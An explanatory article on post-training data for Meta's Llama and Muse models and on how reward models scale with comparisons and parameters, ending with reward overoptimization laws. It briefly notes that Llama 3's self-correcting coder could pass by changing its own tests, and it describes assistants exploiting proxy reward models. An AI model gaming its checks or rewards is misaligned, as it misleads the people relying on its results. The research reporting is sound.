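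## Meta's use of demonstrations and comparisons in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta described in detail how it divided human work on Llama 2, released in July 2023, between writing answers and judging them. It collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons for each demonstration. A year later, for Llama 3, models wrote most of the demonstrations, and people mainly supplied prompts and comparisons.

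### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

Meta began fine-tuning Llama 2 on public instruction datasets, as it had with the first Llama models, but found that many third-party datasets lacked variety and quality, particularly for conversation. According to *Llama 2*, results improved notably when the team set aside millions of these examples and used fewer, better ones from its own contractors. Meta did not publish scores for the two datasets, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Meta also found that demonstrations from different contractors could produce markedly different models.

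The team then carefully compared the human answers in 180 examples with answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the human ones. They concluded that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough for a high-quality result, and that annotators' time would be better spent on comparisons.

Meta does not say how often the model's answer was better, or whether the judges knew which answers came from the model. The result is also what one would expect if the model had learned, by imitation, to write about as well as the annotators whose answers it was trained on. More answers of the same standard would probably have added little. But the check does not rule out gains from better writers, or from demonstrations of skills missing from the first 27,540, like the 30 dialogues that improved LIMA.

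### Why judging can teach more than writing

When the Llama 2 project started, many Meta researchers preferred demonstrations because they provide more training signal. A written answer of 200 tokens gives the model 200 tokens to predict, while a comparison only records which of two answers is better. By the end, the researchers thought comparisons had been highly effective, especially given their cost.

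Part of Meta's explanation for the benefit of RLHF is that people write very differently from one another, and an SFT model learns to reproduce this variation, including the worst answers. Meta argues that annotators are more consistent when comparing two answers, so a reward model can learn to give bad answers low scores and RLHF can make them rarer. Meta's plots show low-scoring answers gradually disappearing from the SFT model to the later RLHF versions. This is weak evidence of better quality because RLHF trains the assistant to raise those scores.

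Demonstrations also limit the model to what the best annotators can write. Comparisons do not have the same limit, since someone who could not write a good sonnet may still recognise the better of two. Suppose a model writes as well as the average annotator, and developers sample ten of its answers to a prompt. If a perfect judge picks the best, that answer will on average be better than about 91 per cent of those the model could give. Fine-tuning on answers chosen this way can raise the model above the annotators' average without anyone writing a better answer.

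Meta measured the potential for improvement by sampling up to 100 answers per prompt. The highest reward rose with the number of samples, while the median stayed the same. The gain from picking the highest-reward answer is smaller than it would be with a perfect reward model, because real reward models make mistakes.

### New comparisons for each new model

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two different versions of the model. The annotator also marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta chose this method over others, such as ranking several answers, because it allowed the widest variety of prompts.

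Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train better reward models, which it then used to train five successive versions of the assistant, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It used only rejection sampling up to version 4, then added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. The 70-billion-parameter model generated the answers for rejection sampling, and Meta trained the smaller assistants on them too. After training each version, Meta had annotators compare the newest assistant's answers and repeated the process with those comparisons.

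The table shows five of the 14 batches.

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

The batches grew because Meta hired more annotators and the existing ones became faster. The last three batches contain 45 per cent of all the comparisons. Annotators were also judging different material by the end, and one sign of how much it had changed is that answers in the last batch were more than 60 per cent longer than in the first.

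Old comparisons become less useful as the assistant's answers change. Suppose an early assistant often wanders off the subject. Comparisons of its answers train the reward model to give higher scores to those that stay on the subject. Once the assistant nearly always does so, this training no longer helps to choose between its answers, which may now differ only in whether a detail is correct. The reward model has seen few such pairs, so its choices may be little better than chance. RLHF adds to the problem because it can push the assistant towards answers unlike any the annotators have judged. Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly in these conditions, so it collected comparisons of the latest assistant's answers before each new round of tuning.

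Comparisons of other models' answers can still be useful. Meta also used about 1.5 million public comparisons, most of which did not involve Llama 2. It kept them in the training data because it saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

Good answers from earlier versions also remained useful. Meta trained version 3 only on answers sampled from version 2, and it was worse at writing rhyming poetry than its predecessors. From then on, Meta included the best answers from all earlier versions in training. Meta reports that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

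As the assistant improved, annotators found it harder to choose between two good answers. The share of pairs they marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Annotators agree less often on close pairs, so the useful information probably grew more slowly than the running total in the table.

### How quality changed between versions

Meta writes that it checked major versions with human evaluators, but its published version-by-version results come from automatic judges. When scored by Meta's own reward models, the assistant overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after version 3. Those reward models were likely to favour an assistant trained to score well on them, so Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. The assistant's advantage was smaller under GPT-4, but the latest version was still preferred to ChatGPT more than 60 per cent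 of the time.

Meta compared its final 70B Llama 2 assistant with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, each judged by three people. Llama 2 won 36 per cent of the comparisons, tied 31.5 per cent and lost about 32.5 per cent. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. Meta had given ChatGPT the same general instructions as Llama 2, and when it removed them, Llama 2's win rate rose to 44 per cent.

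Safety testing provides the closest thing to a human measure of progress over time. Each tester initially found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that made the 7B assistant break the safety rules, and this fell to 0.45 after several rounds of testing and refinement. The paper has no similar human measure of helpfulness, so it does not show how much people's ratings improved with each new batch of comparisons.

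### What Meta's spending reveals

Meta's decisions reflect the returns its researchers expected from each kind of data, at prices they did not publish. A comparison is probably cheaper than a demonstration, so the 51-to-1 ratio of comparisons to demonstrations overstates the difference in spending. If a demonstration cost ten times as much as a comparison, Meta would have spent about five times as much on comparisons as on demonstrations.

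Meta stopped writing demonstrations after collecting 27,540 because it judged that more comparisons would be a better use of annotators' time than more demonstrations. This does not imply that the comparisons contributed more in total, or that they would have worked as well without the demonstrations. Meta also spent some of its annotation budget on testing, by having annotators compare answers from the new and previous versions to check that the new one had not become worse.

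The five versions do not form a scaling curve, because between versions Meta changed the prompts, the answers available for fine-tuning and eventually the training algorithm, as well as the number of comparisons. In a controlled experiment, researchers would start from one SFT model and train separate reward models on, say, 100,000, 400,000 and 1.4 million comparisons drawn at random from the same pool. They would then train an assistant with each reward model and ask people to compare the assistants. Meta varied the amount of safety data and found that more of it made the assistant safer. For helpfulness comparisons, it reported the effect of data size only on the reward model. The reward model's accuracy was still rising at the largest data size, and Meta inferred that the assistant would improve too.

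### Six rounds and mostly synthetic answers in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a similar process for the 8B, 70B and 405B assistants that Meta released in July 2024. Meta ran six rounds, each with new comparisons and new demonstrations. For rejection sampling, the latest assistant usually wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from an annotator. Meta then fine-tuned the base model on the selected answers and other demonstrations, and finished each round with DPO.

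Meta used all the comparisons it had collected to train the reward model, but mainly the most recent batches for DPO, because the answers in those batches were closer to what the current model would write. A reward model has to recognise both good and bad answers, so old comparisons can still help train it. But DPO gains little from making a bad answer less likely if the assistant would hardly ever give it.

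For both purposes, Meta discarded pairs in which the preferred answer was only slightly or marginally better. The Llama 2 reward model had been trained to give a bigger difference in score when annotators expressed a stronger preference. Meta dropped this feature, whose benefit had shrunk as the amount of data grew.

Annotators could also improve the answer they preferred without writing a new one from scratch, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. This gave Meta a ranking of three answers, with the improved one at the top.

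The report gives the share of each kind of data but no totals for comparisons or demonstrations. The table leaves out safety data, which Meta describes separately.

| Kind of data | Share of comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Coding | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-style questions | not listed | 8.1% |
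| Long documents | not listed | 0.1% |

General English makes up a much larger share of the comparisons than of the demonstrations, which contain proportionally more coding and reasoning. One likely reason is that a program can check many coding and mathematics answers, so Meta could generate demonstrations in bulk and remove the failures. Judging the quality of a conversation required people or a reward model trained on their choices.

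The report does give counts for synthetic coding data, which total more than 2.7 million examples. If all of them had been in the final SFT mix, where coding accounts for 14.9 per cent, the mix would have contained about 18 million examples. The actual mix was probably much smaller, because Meta changed it in every round and removed low-quality examples and near-duplicates.

Backtranslation, one of two methods that produced most of the coding examples, yielded about 1.2 million dialogues. The model wrote, for example, an explanation of existing code, then recreated the code from the explanation alone. If the new code closely matched the original, the explanation was probably accurate. Meta kept the examples that the model rated highest.

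The other method produced about a million dialogues. In early experiments, Meta had found that training the 8B and 70B models on code written by a stronger model improved them significantly, but training the 405B model on its own code did not help and could make it worse. Meta therefore had the model write solutions and tests, run them, and use the error messages to revise its work. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. This check was imperfect because the model could also pass by changing its own tests.

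In both the 405B result and the 180-example check for Llama 2, the model could learn little from demonstrations because it could already write similar answers. Running the code gave the 405B model information it did not have, as human comparisons had done for Llama 2.

To clean its training data, Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade coding answers for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with perfect grades. Benchmark scores fell because this filter removed too many answers to difficult prompts. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty.

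Demonstrations written by linguists and native speakers made up only 2.4 per cent of Llama 3's multilingual SFT data, even though fluent writing mattered there. Existing language tasks supplied 44.2 per cent, translated reasoning problems 34.6 per cent, and rejection sampling 18.8 per cent. The 2.4 per cent figure understates people's contribution, however, because they also wrote the prompts for the rejection-sampled answers and made the comparisons used to train the reward model.

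Pretraining the 405B Llama 3 model took almost 50 times as much computation as pretraining the largest Llama 2 model, so the difference in quality between Llama 2 and Llama 3 can't be attributed to the new data alone.

### Removing easy demonstrations in Llama 4

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a further move away from demonstrations. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta used Llama models to identify easy examples and removed them, which cut the SFT data by more than half. It then did a short period of SFT on the rest, followed by reinforcement learning on harder prompts and a small amount of DPO.

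Meta explains that too much SFT or DPO can "over-constrain" a model and limit what it explores during reinforcement learning. If a model has learned only one way to approach a problem, its attempts may all succeed or all fail, leaving no better answers to reinforce. Adding demonstrations could then improve the SFT model while making the final assistant worse. Meta reports that the problem was greatest in reasoning, coding and mathematics, but it does not publish results with and without the easy examples.

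For Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters then still in training, Meta removed 95 per cent of the SFT data. If both models started with the same pool, Behemoth learned from about a tenth as many demonstrations as Maverick. More of the examples may be easy for a larger model, but Meta also cites efficiency, and training such a large model is expensive. The remaining datasets were not necessarily small, since five per cent of 20 million examples, for instance, would still be a million.

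Meta has also gained a cheap source of data in people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. The Llama 2 annotations contained no Meta user data, but Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists these conversations among the training data for Llama 4. They could supply many realistic prompts, although the description covers training in general and does not specify whether Meta used them in post-training.

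### Less disclosure for the Muse models

Meta has published less about post-training data for its 2026 models. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no figures for demonstrations or comparisons. It reports steady improvement with more reinforcement learning steps, including on tasks the model had not seen in training. It also reports that more than 1,000 physicians helped prepare health data. Specialists may still be able to improve on answers from a model that already writes as well as general annotators, but Meta does not report how much the physicians' work contributed.

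In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model developed from Muse Spark. According to Verdict, its post-training combined SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a smaller one on the smaller model's own answers. The *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* model card on Hugging Face describes the training data as public, third-party and Meta product data, which outside contractors and Meta staff selected and improved. NVIDIA lists the amount of training data as undisclosed.

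Meta is still investing in data. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal memo described one Meta unit as "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". But without figures like those for Llama 2, outsiders cannot tell how Meta now divides its effort between demonstrations, comparisons and tasks for reinforcement learning.

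## How reward models improve with more comparisons and more parameters

Llama 2's reward model was still becoming more accurate when Meta stopped collecting comparisons, which its researchers saw as a reason to collect more. Disagreement among annotators would eventually have limited its accuracy, however. Later studies with many times more data found that some kinds of judgement improve far more than others.

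### Early curves from OpenAI and Meta

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 per cent, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8 per cent.

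If the reported gains are in percentage points, as seems likely, matching the effect of doubling the model's size took about three times as many comparisons. Across the range tested, more data added about 3 points and more parameters about 11. But the amount of data varied only by a factor of eight, so the results can be used to estimate the rate of improvement within that range but not to find where the rate changes.

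Larger models were also better at detecting mistakes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 92.9 per cent of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 97.2 per cent. Both models favoured longer summaries. When a human editor improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model preferred the edited version only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people.

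Three years later, Meta trained reward models of several sizes as its weekly batches of comparisons arrived, eventually using about 20 times as many. *Llama 2* reports that accuracy rose with more data, and that larger models were more accurate when trained on a similar amount. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing, and each batch contained answers from newer assistants. A reward model trained only on the early batches had never seen answers like those in the later tests, so some of the gain probably came from training on newer answers, not only from having more comparisons.

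### The limit set by disagreement

The table shows the accuracy of each of the two reward models in *Llama 2* on its own kind of comparison, grouped by how strongly annotators preferred one answer over the other.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
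| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On near-ties, both models do little better than chance. If annotators are also close to guessing on these pairs, more data won't help much. The mix of pairs can therefore change the average accuracy substantially. Suppose a test set contains 30 per cent of each of the first three ratings and 10 per cent near-ties. The helpfulness model would score 68.2 per cent. With 10 per cent "significantly better" pairs and 30 per cent near-ties instead, it would score 63.0 per cent. That drop is as large as the gain from almost five doublings of data at Stiennon and colleagues' rate.

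A reward model can predict a person's choice more often than another person would, because it can learn the majority view. If the same share p of annotators prefers the more popular answer in every pair, a model that always picks that answer matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability p, while two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, which gives a p of about 0.84. Under this assumption, a reward model could predict a random contractor's choice at most about 84 per cent of the time.

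If the contractors were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.6 per cent. The real ceiling lies somewhere between these two cases, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to locate it. InstructGPT's reward models scored 72.4 per cent, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 11 percentage points below the ceiling.

Much of the disagreement between annotators is a matter of taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs of answers in which four annotators judged each pair. In 39 per cent of the pairs, annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. In a sample of these pairs, length contributed to 38 per cent of the disagreements and factual or other errors to only 14 per cent. More comparisons can show more precisely what the majority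 prefers, but readers will still differ over how long an answer should be.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. This happened even when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. Reward models that predicted a range of scores were better at identifying the pairs where annotators disagreed.

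Disagreement may also explain why larger reward models did not always help. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports only a marginal gain between reward models of 6 and 32 billion parameters, with about 65 per cent agreement with human judgement. In *It Takes Two* (2024), the Llama 2 7B reward model agreed with people about which of the assistant's own answers was better 60.5 per cent of the time, and the 70B version 60.4 per cent. The models may have reached the ceiling set by disagreement, or the answers may have been too far from the training data for a larger model to help.

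### Fifteen million forum votes

Collecting tens of millions of human comparisons is too expensive, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on Stack Exchange answers in *WorldPM*. For each question, they picked two answers with different net votes and labelled the higher-voted one as preferred, which produced about 15 million pairs. They then trained Qwen2.5 reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the data.

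The choice of forum mattered in a trial that used 800,000 pairs from each site. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4 per cent on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training on pairs from the mathematics board alone worked almost as well as training on pairs from the whole of Stack Exchange, even for general chat, so some of what the model learns from the votes evidently carries over to other subjects.

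Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on 12 test sets as training proceeded, and found three patterns.

- *Deceptive answers.* These tests pair a good answer with one that looks good but contains an inserted error, leaves something out or misses the question. Loss fell as a power law at all three model sizes.
- *Questions with a right answer.* These cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and checkable instructions. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six tests. The 7B model improved slightly on two and became worse on some of the hardest, while the 72B model improved on all of them.
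- *Subjective preferences.* These came from users of Chatbot Arena, trained annotators and GPT-4. Loss soon stopped falling or began to rise, and the 7B and 72B models performed about equally well.

The second pattern makes sense if a reward model must be able to work out an answer before it can learn to reward that answer. A small model trained on millions of votes for correct code may learn only what popular code looks like. More comparisons would then help only once the model is large enough. A team that tested only the 1.5B model would conclude that more comparisons don't help.

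The 72B run also had a sudden drop in training loss after about 12.6 million pairs, which Wang and colleagues call a "moment of epiphany". They interpret it as the model discovering a more general way to represent preferences. The drop happened in one run, and a brief instability in training could produce a similar drop, so it is weak evidence that other reward models will improve suddenly at that scale.

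### Why subjective preferences did not improve

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective results largely to style. Early in training, their models relied on length and formatting even more than the forum's voters did. On held-out forum pairs, the models were right in 82 per cent of cases where voters preferred the longer answer, but in only 57 per cent where voters preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer then rose steadily with more data. If chat users and GPT-4 favour long answers with plenty of formatting, a reward model that learns to ignore these features will match their choices less often even as it judges content better.

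To test this, the researchers predicted each choice from a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers in reward score, length, lists, headings and bold text. With style accounted for, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except on GPT-4's preferences, where it remained slightly behind. This supports their explanation of why the larger model had shown no benefit. More training data still brought no improvement, and they leave the reason as an open question.

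Style can't be the main reason the curve was flat for trained annotators. Their judgements come from HelpSteer2, a small but carefully labelled dataset, and accounting for style hardly changed the loss on them.

A reward model's loss might rise partly because the model becomes more confident with training, even if it doesn't choose worse answers. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a model that scores the popular answer 2 points higher has an average loss of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for a gap of 0.4, but its accuracy is 60 per cent in both cases. However, the style test removes this effect by rescaling the scores, and the trend was still flat.

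Two other results suggest that the forum votes measure something different from the preferences in the tests. Wang and colleagues generated 256 answers to each test prompt and had the reward model pick one. Two language models then judged the picks by subjective criteria. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, the picks kept improving until 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge's instructions do not mention conciseness, the 72B model's picks were best after only 600,000 pairs.

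The researchers also trained the 72B model further on general preference data. With 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, training on 15 million forum votes first raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena preferences from 64.8 to 66.7 per cent. With 800,000 pairs from a broad public collection, accuracy was 68.1 per cent without the forum votes and 68.9 per cent with them. Training on the votes before the small dataset therefore raised accuracy less than replacing that dataset with a larger and more relevant one.

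### Sorting 40 million comparisons

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (not the DEITA team) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 per cent of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models. The team selected 26 million pairs and trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on them.

The team began with a loop in which people and language models shared the labelling. The models first described each pair, including the type of task, how contested the choice was and what a good answer should contain. People then checked some of the pairs, using search engines and running code where needed. The team trained a reward model on labels from the language models and tested it on the pairs people had checked.

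For each pair the reward model judged wrongly, the program fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched fewer for pairs the model judged correctly and with confidence. Several language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had labelled. The team repeated this eight times, so that each round concentrated on the current reward model's weak points.

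After about a million pairs, the process became automatic. The program kept a pair if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and also with either the best reward model from the loop or the language models' verdict. Fewer than 20 annotators together judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for nine months, so the dataset of 26 million pairs rests on roughly 100,000 human judgements.

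The resulting models all learned from the same data, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. The table gives accuracy on Chatbot Arena preferences and on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more appealing style, followed by the average over seven benchmarks.

| Starting model | Arena preferences | RM-Bench, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.3 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
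| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.5 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.6 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.6 | 57.8 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.1 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

Scores on subjective preferences clearly improve with size here, by about 1.4 points per doubling for Qwen3, which is close to the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured. The flat result in *WorldPM* therefore doesn't apply to subjective judgement in general. Qwen3's average score rises by about 2.9 points per doubling between the two smallest models, but by only 1.5 between the two largest. The starting model also matters. At 8 billion parameters, Llama scores 6.5 points higher than Qwen3, a larger difference than Qwen3 gains from 1.7 to 8 billion.

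### Curated and uncurated comparisons

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the sorting contributed, using an earlier pool of 16 million pairs. They trained reward models on the pairs accumulated after each round of the loop, handling the labels in different ways. The table shows the models' average benchmark scores.

| Treatment of the pairs | Starting set | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
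| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, no human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected pairs reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

The filtered sets are smaller than the original ones, so their advantage cannot come from quantity. The last row is the closest to an equal-size comparison, because it adds the rejected pairs back with their labels swapped. The reward model sees many of the same answers as in the first row but learns the opposite preference for some of them, and it scores nearly 11 points higher.

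Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs produced a model no better than the one trained on the starting set. This suggests that many of the labels are wrong in the same way, for example because a model judge favours longer answers, or that the new pairs repeat what the reward model has already learned. Random mistakes could hardly have this effect. If a share e of labels is wrong at random, learning the same thing takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many when a fifth are wrong, and 12 million extra pairs should easily make up for that.

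The score kept rising as the curated set grew, but most of the gain came from the early pairs. An 8B model trained on 290,000 pairs, 1.8 per cent of the mixture, already outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Human annotation helped much more when annotators had guidance and tools. In the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points. Descriptions of what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. Some disagreement between annotators therefore comes from mistakes that better tools can prevent, which raises the accuracy a reward model can reach. The benchmarks may favour this procedure somewhat, because GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for one of them and language models helped to write the guidelines that Skywork's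 annotators followed.

### Why different measures of accuracy diverge

A reward model usually scores highest on comparisons collected in the same way as its training data. Liu and colleagues trained one on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, and it predicted other Arena votes 69.4 per cent of the time, better than a model trained on any other public dataset. A model trained on all the public datasets together predicted 65.5 per cent of them. However, the combined model had a higher average score over seven benchmarks, at 68.9 compared with 61.7 for the Arena-trained model.

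A reward model's accuracy also depends on how hard the test is. The final helpfulness model in *Llama 2* scored 63.2 per cent on Meta's own comparisons and 80.0 per cent on a Stanford set of Reddit preferences. The gap arose because Meta's pairs were harder, and GPT-4 got only 58.6 per cent of them right.

Comparing reward models from different teams does not isolate the effect of size, because their training data also differ. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the test based on Arena votes, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model was right on 57.5 per cent of pairs with similar answers, while an 8-billion-parameter model was right on 62.9 per cent. Given the different training data, this result does not show that the extra parameters were harmful.

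Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model than accuracy on random pairs, because training moves the assistant towards answers that score well. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one answer in a hundred. Only 2 per cent of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw barely affects accuracy. But a set of 100 sampled answers contains at least one 63 per cent of the time, and picking the highest-scoring answer will then select an overrated one. Overoptimization can therefore begin even when the reward model has excellent test results.

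Liu and colleagues trained two assistants with each of four reward models. The last two columns give the assistants' average scores on four chat tests. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama assistant scored 33.2 and the Qwen assistant 40.0.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B assistant | Qwen2.5 7B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
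| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The earlier 8B model and the new 4B model score almost the same on RewardBench, yet one made the Llama assistant worse and the other improved it by 5 points. The average over seven benchmarks ranks all four reward models correctly for both assistants. With only four models, that ranking could be partly luck, but it supports using several kinds of test instead of one.

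### Larger judges and more votes in 2026

Recent work has also looked for gains by prompting general assistants to judge answers, instead of adding comparisons and parameters to a model that outputs a single score. *RMGAP* (2026) tests both approaches on diverse preferences. Qwen3-235B, prompted as a judge, chose correctly in 69.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 70.0 per cent for the 8B Qwen3 reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The larger model's rankings were also far less consistent, at 16 per cent against 58. Training on good comparisons made up for a roughly thirtyfold difference in size, at least on this test.

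A reward model that writes out its judgement can also judge the same answers several times and take a vote. In *RRC* (2026), accuracy rose with the number of votes for models of about 3 billion parameters, but each additional vote helped less. Developers can therefore gain some accuracy by using more computation during judging, without collecting new data.

Other researchers are changing where the labels come from or how much each one counts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators to label up to 300,000 comparisons, which gives the experiment a known standard of quality that human judgements lack. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights comparisons differently in training, so a doubtful one can contribute a little, whereas a filter like Skywork's must keep, reverse or discard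 it.

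## Whether more preference data makes a better assistant

A reward model that predicts preferences more accurately is useful only if training an assistant against it produces better answers. As the assistant learns to score highly on the reward model, the quality of its answers first rises and then falls. Extra comparisons are worth collecting if they raise the peak quality or delay the decline.

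### Where quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall at OpenAI. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of an answer's quality. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and optimised a GPT-3 assistant against the proxies.

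One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten sampled answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. From 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Results on single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

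Gao and his co-authors plotted that curve against how far the assistant had moved from its starting point. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the optimised assistant's answers of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the drift term in the RLHF objective. It is zero if nothing has changed. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, the best of ten answers corresponds to a d of 1.2 and the best of a thousand to 2.4. The gain in gold score, R, follows

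R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the drift penalty in the RLHF objective. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

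Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain at the reinforcement learning peak is β times d. For example, with invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the reinforcement learning gain peaks at 1.79 when d = e^1.5, or 4.48, and falls back to zero at d = 12.18. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with β at 0.35.

| d | KL | Gain, β = 0.4 | Gain, β = 0.35 |
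|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 6.41 | 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 2.18 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0.00 | 1.52 |

Using a larger reward model has an effect similar to moving to the last column. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while β fell smoothly as size increased. In the example, cutting β by an eighth raises the peak by a quarter and doubles the KL at which it occurs.

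More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The researchers found no simple formula for how α and β change with the amount of data.

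Their law also suggests that collecting comparisons in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, would help. If developers cover the same distance d in k equal steps and train a new reward model before each, the formula adds βd log k to the gain. In the example, splitting the distance to the first peak into two steps would add 1.24 to the original gain of 1.79. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested.

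DPO can overoptimise in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fits about as well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact formula.

### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

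The current version of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias of MIT, provides the missing formula for data. It starts from an idealised problem in which the true quality of each possible answer is drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n answers is then, on average, about σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

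An assistant with a KL budget of K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers, so its gain cannot exceed σ√(2K). A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers and provides no information about any others, so the gain also cannot exceed roughly σ√(2 log M). Because the smaller limit applies, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K).

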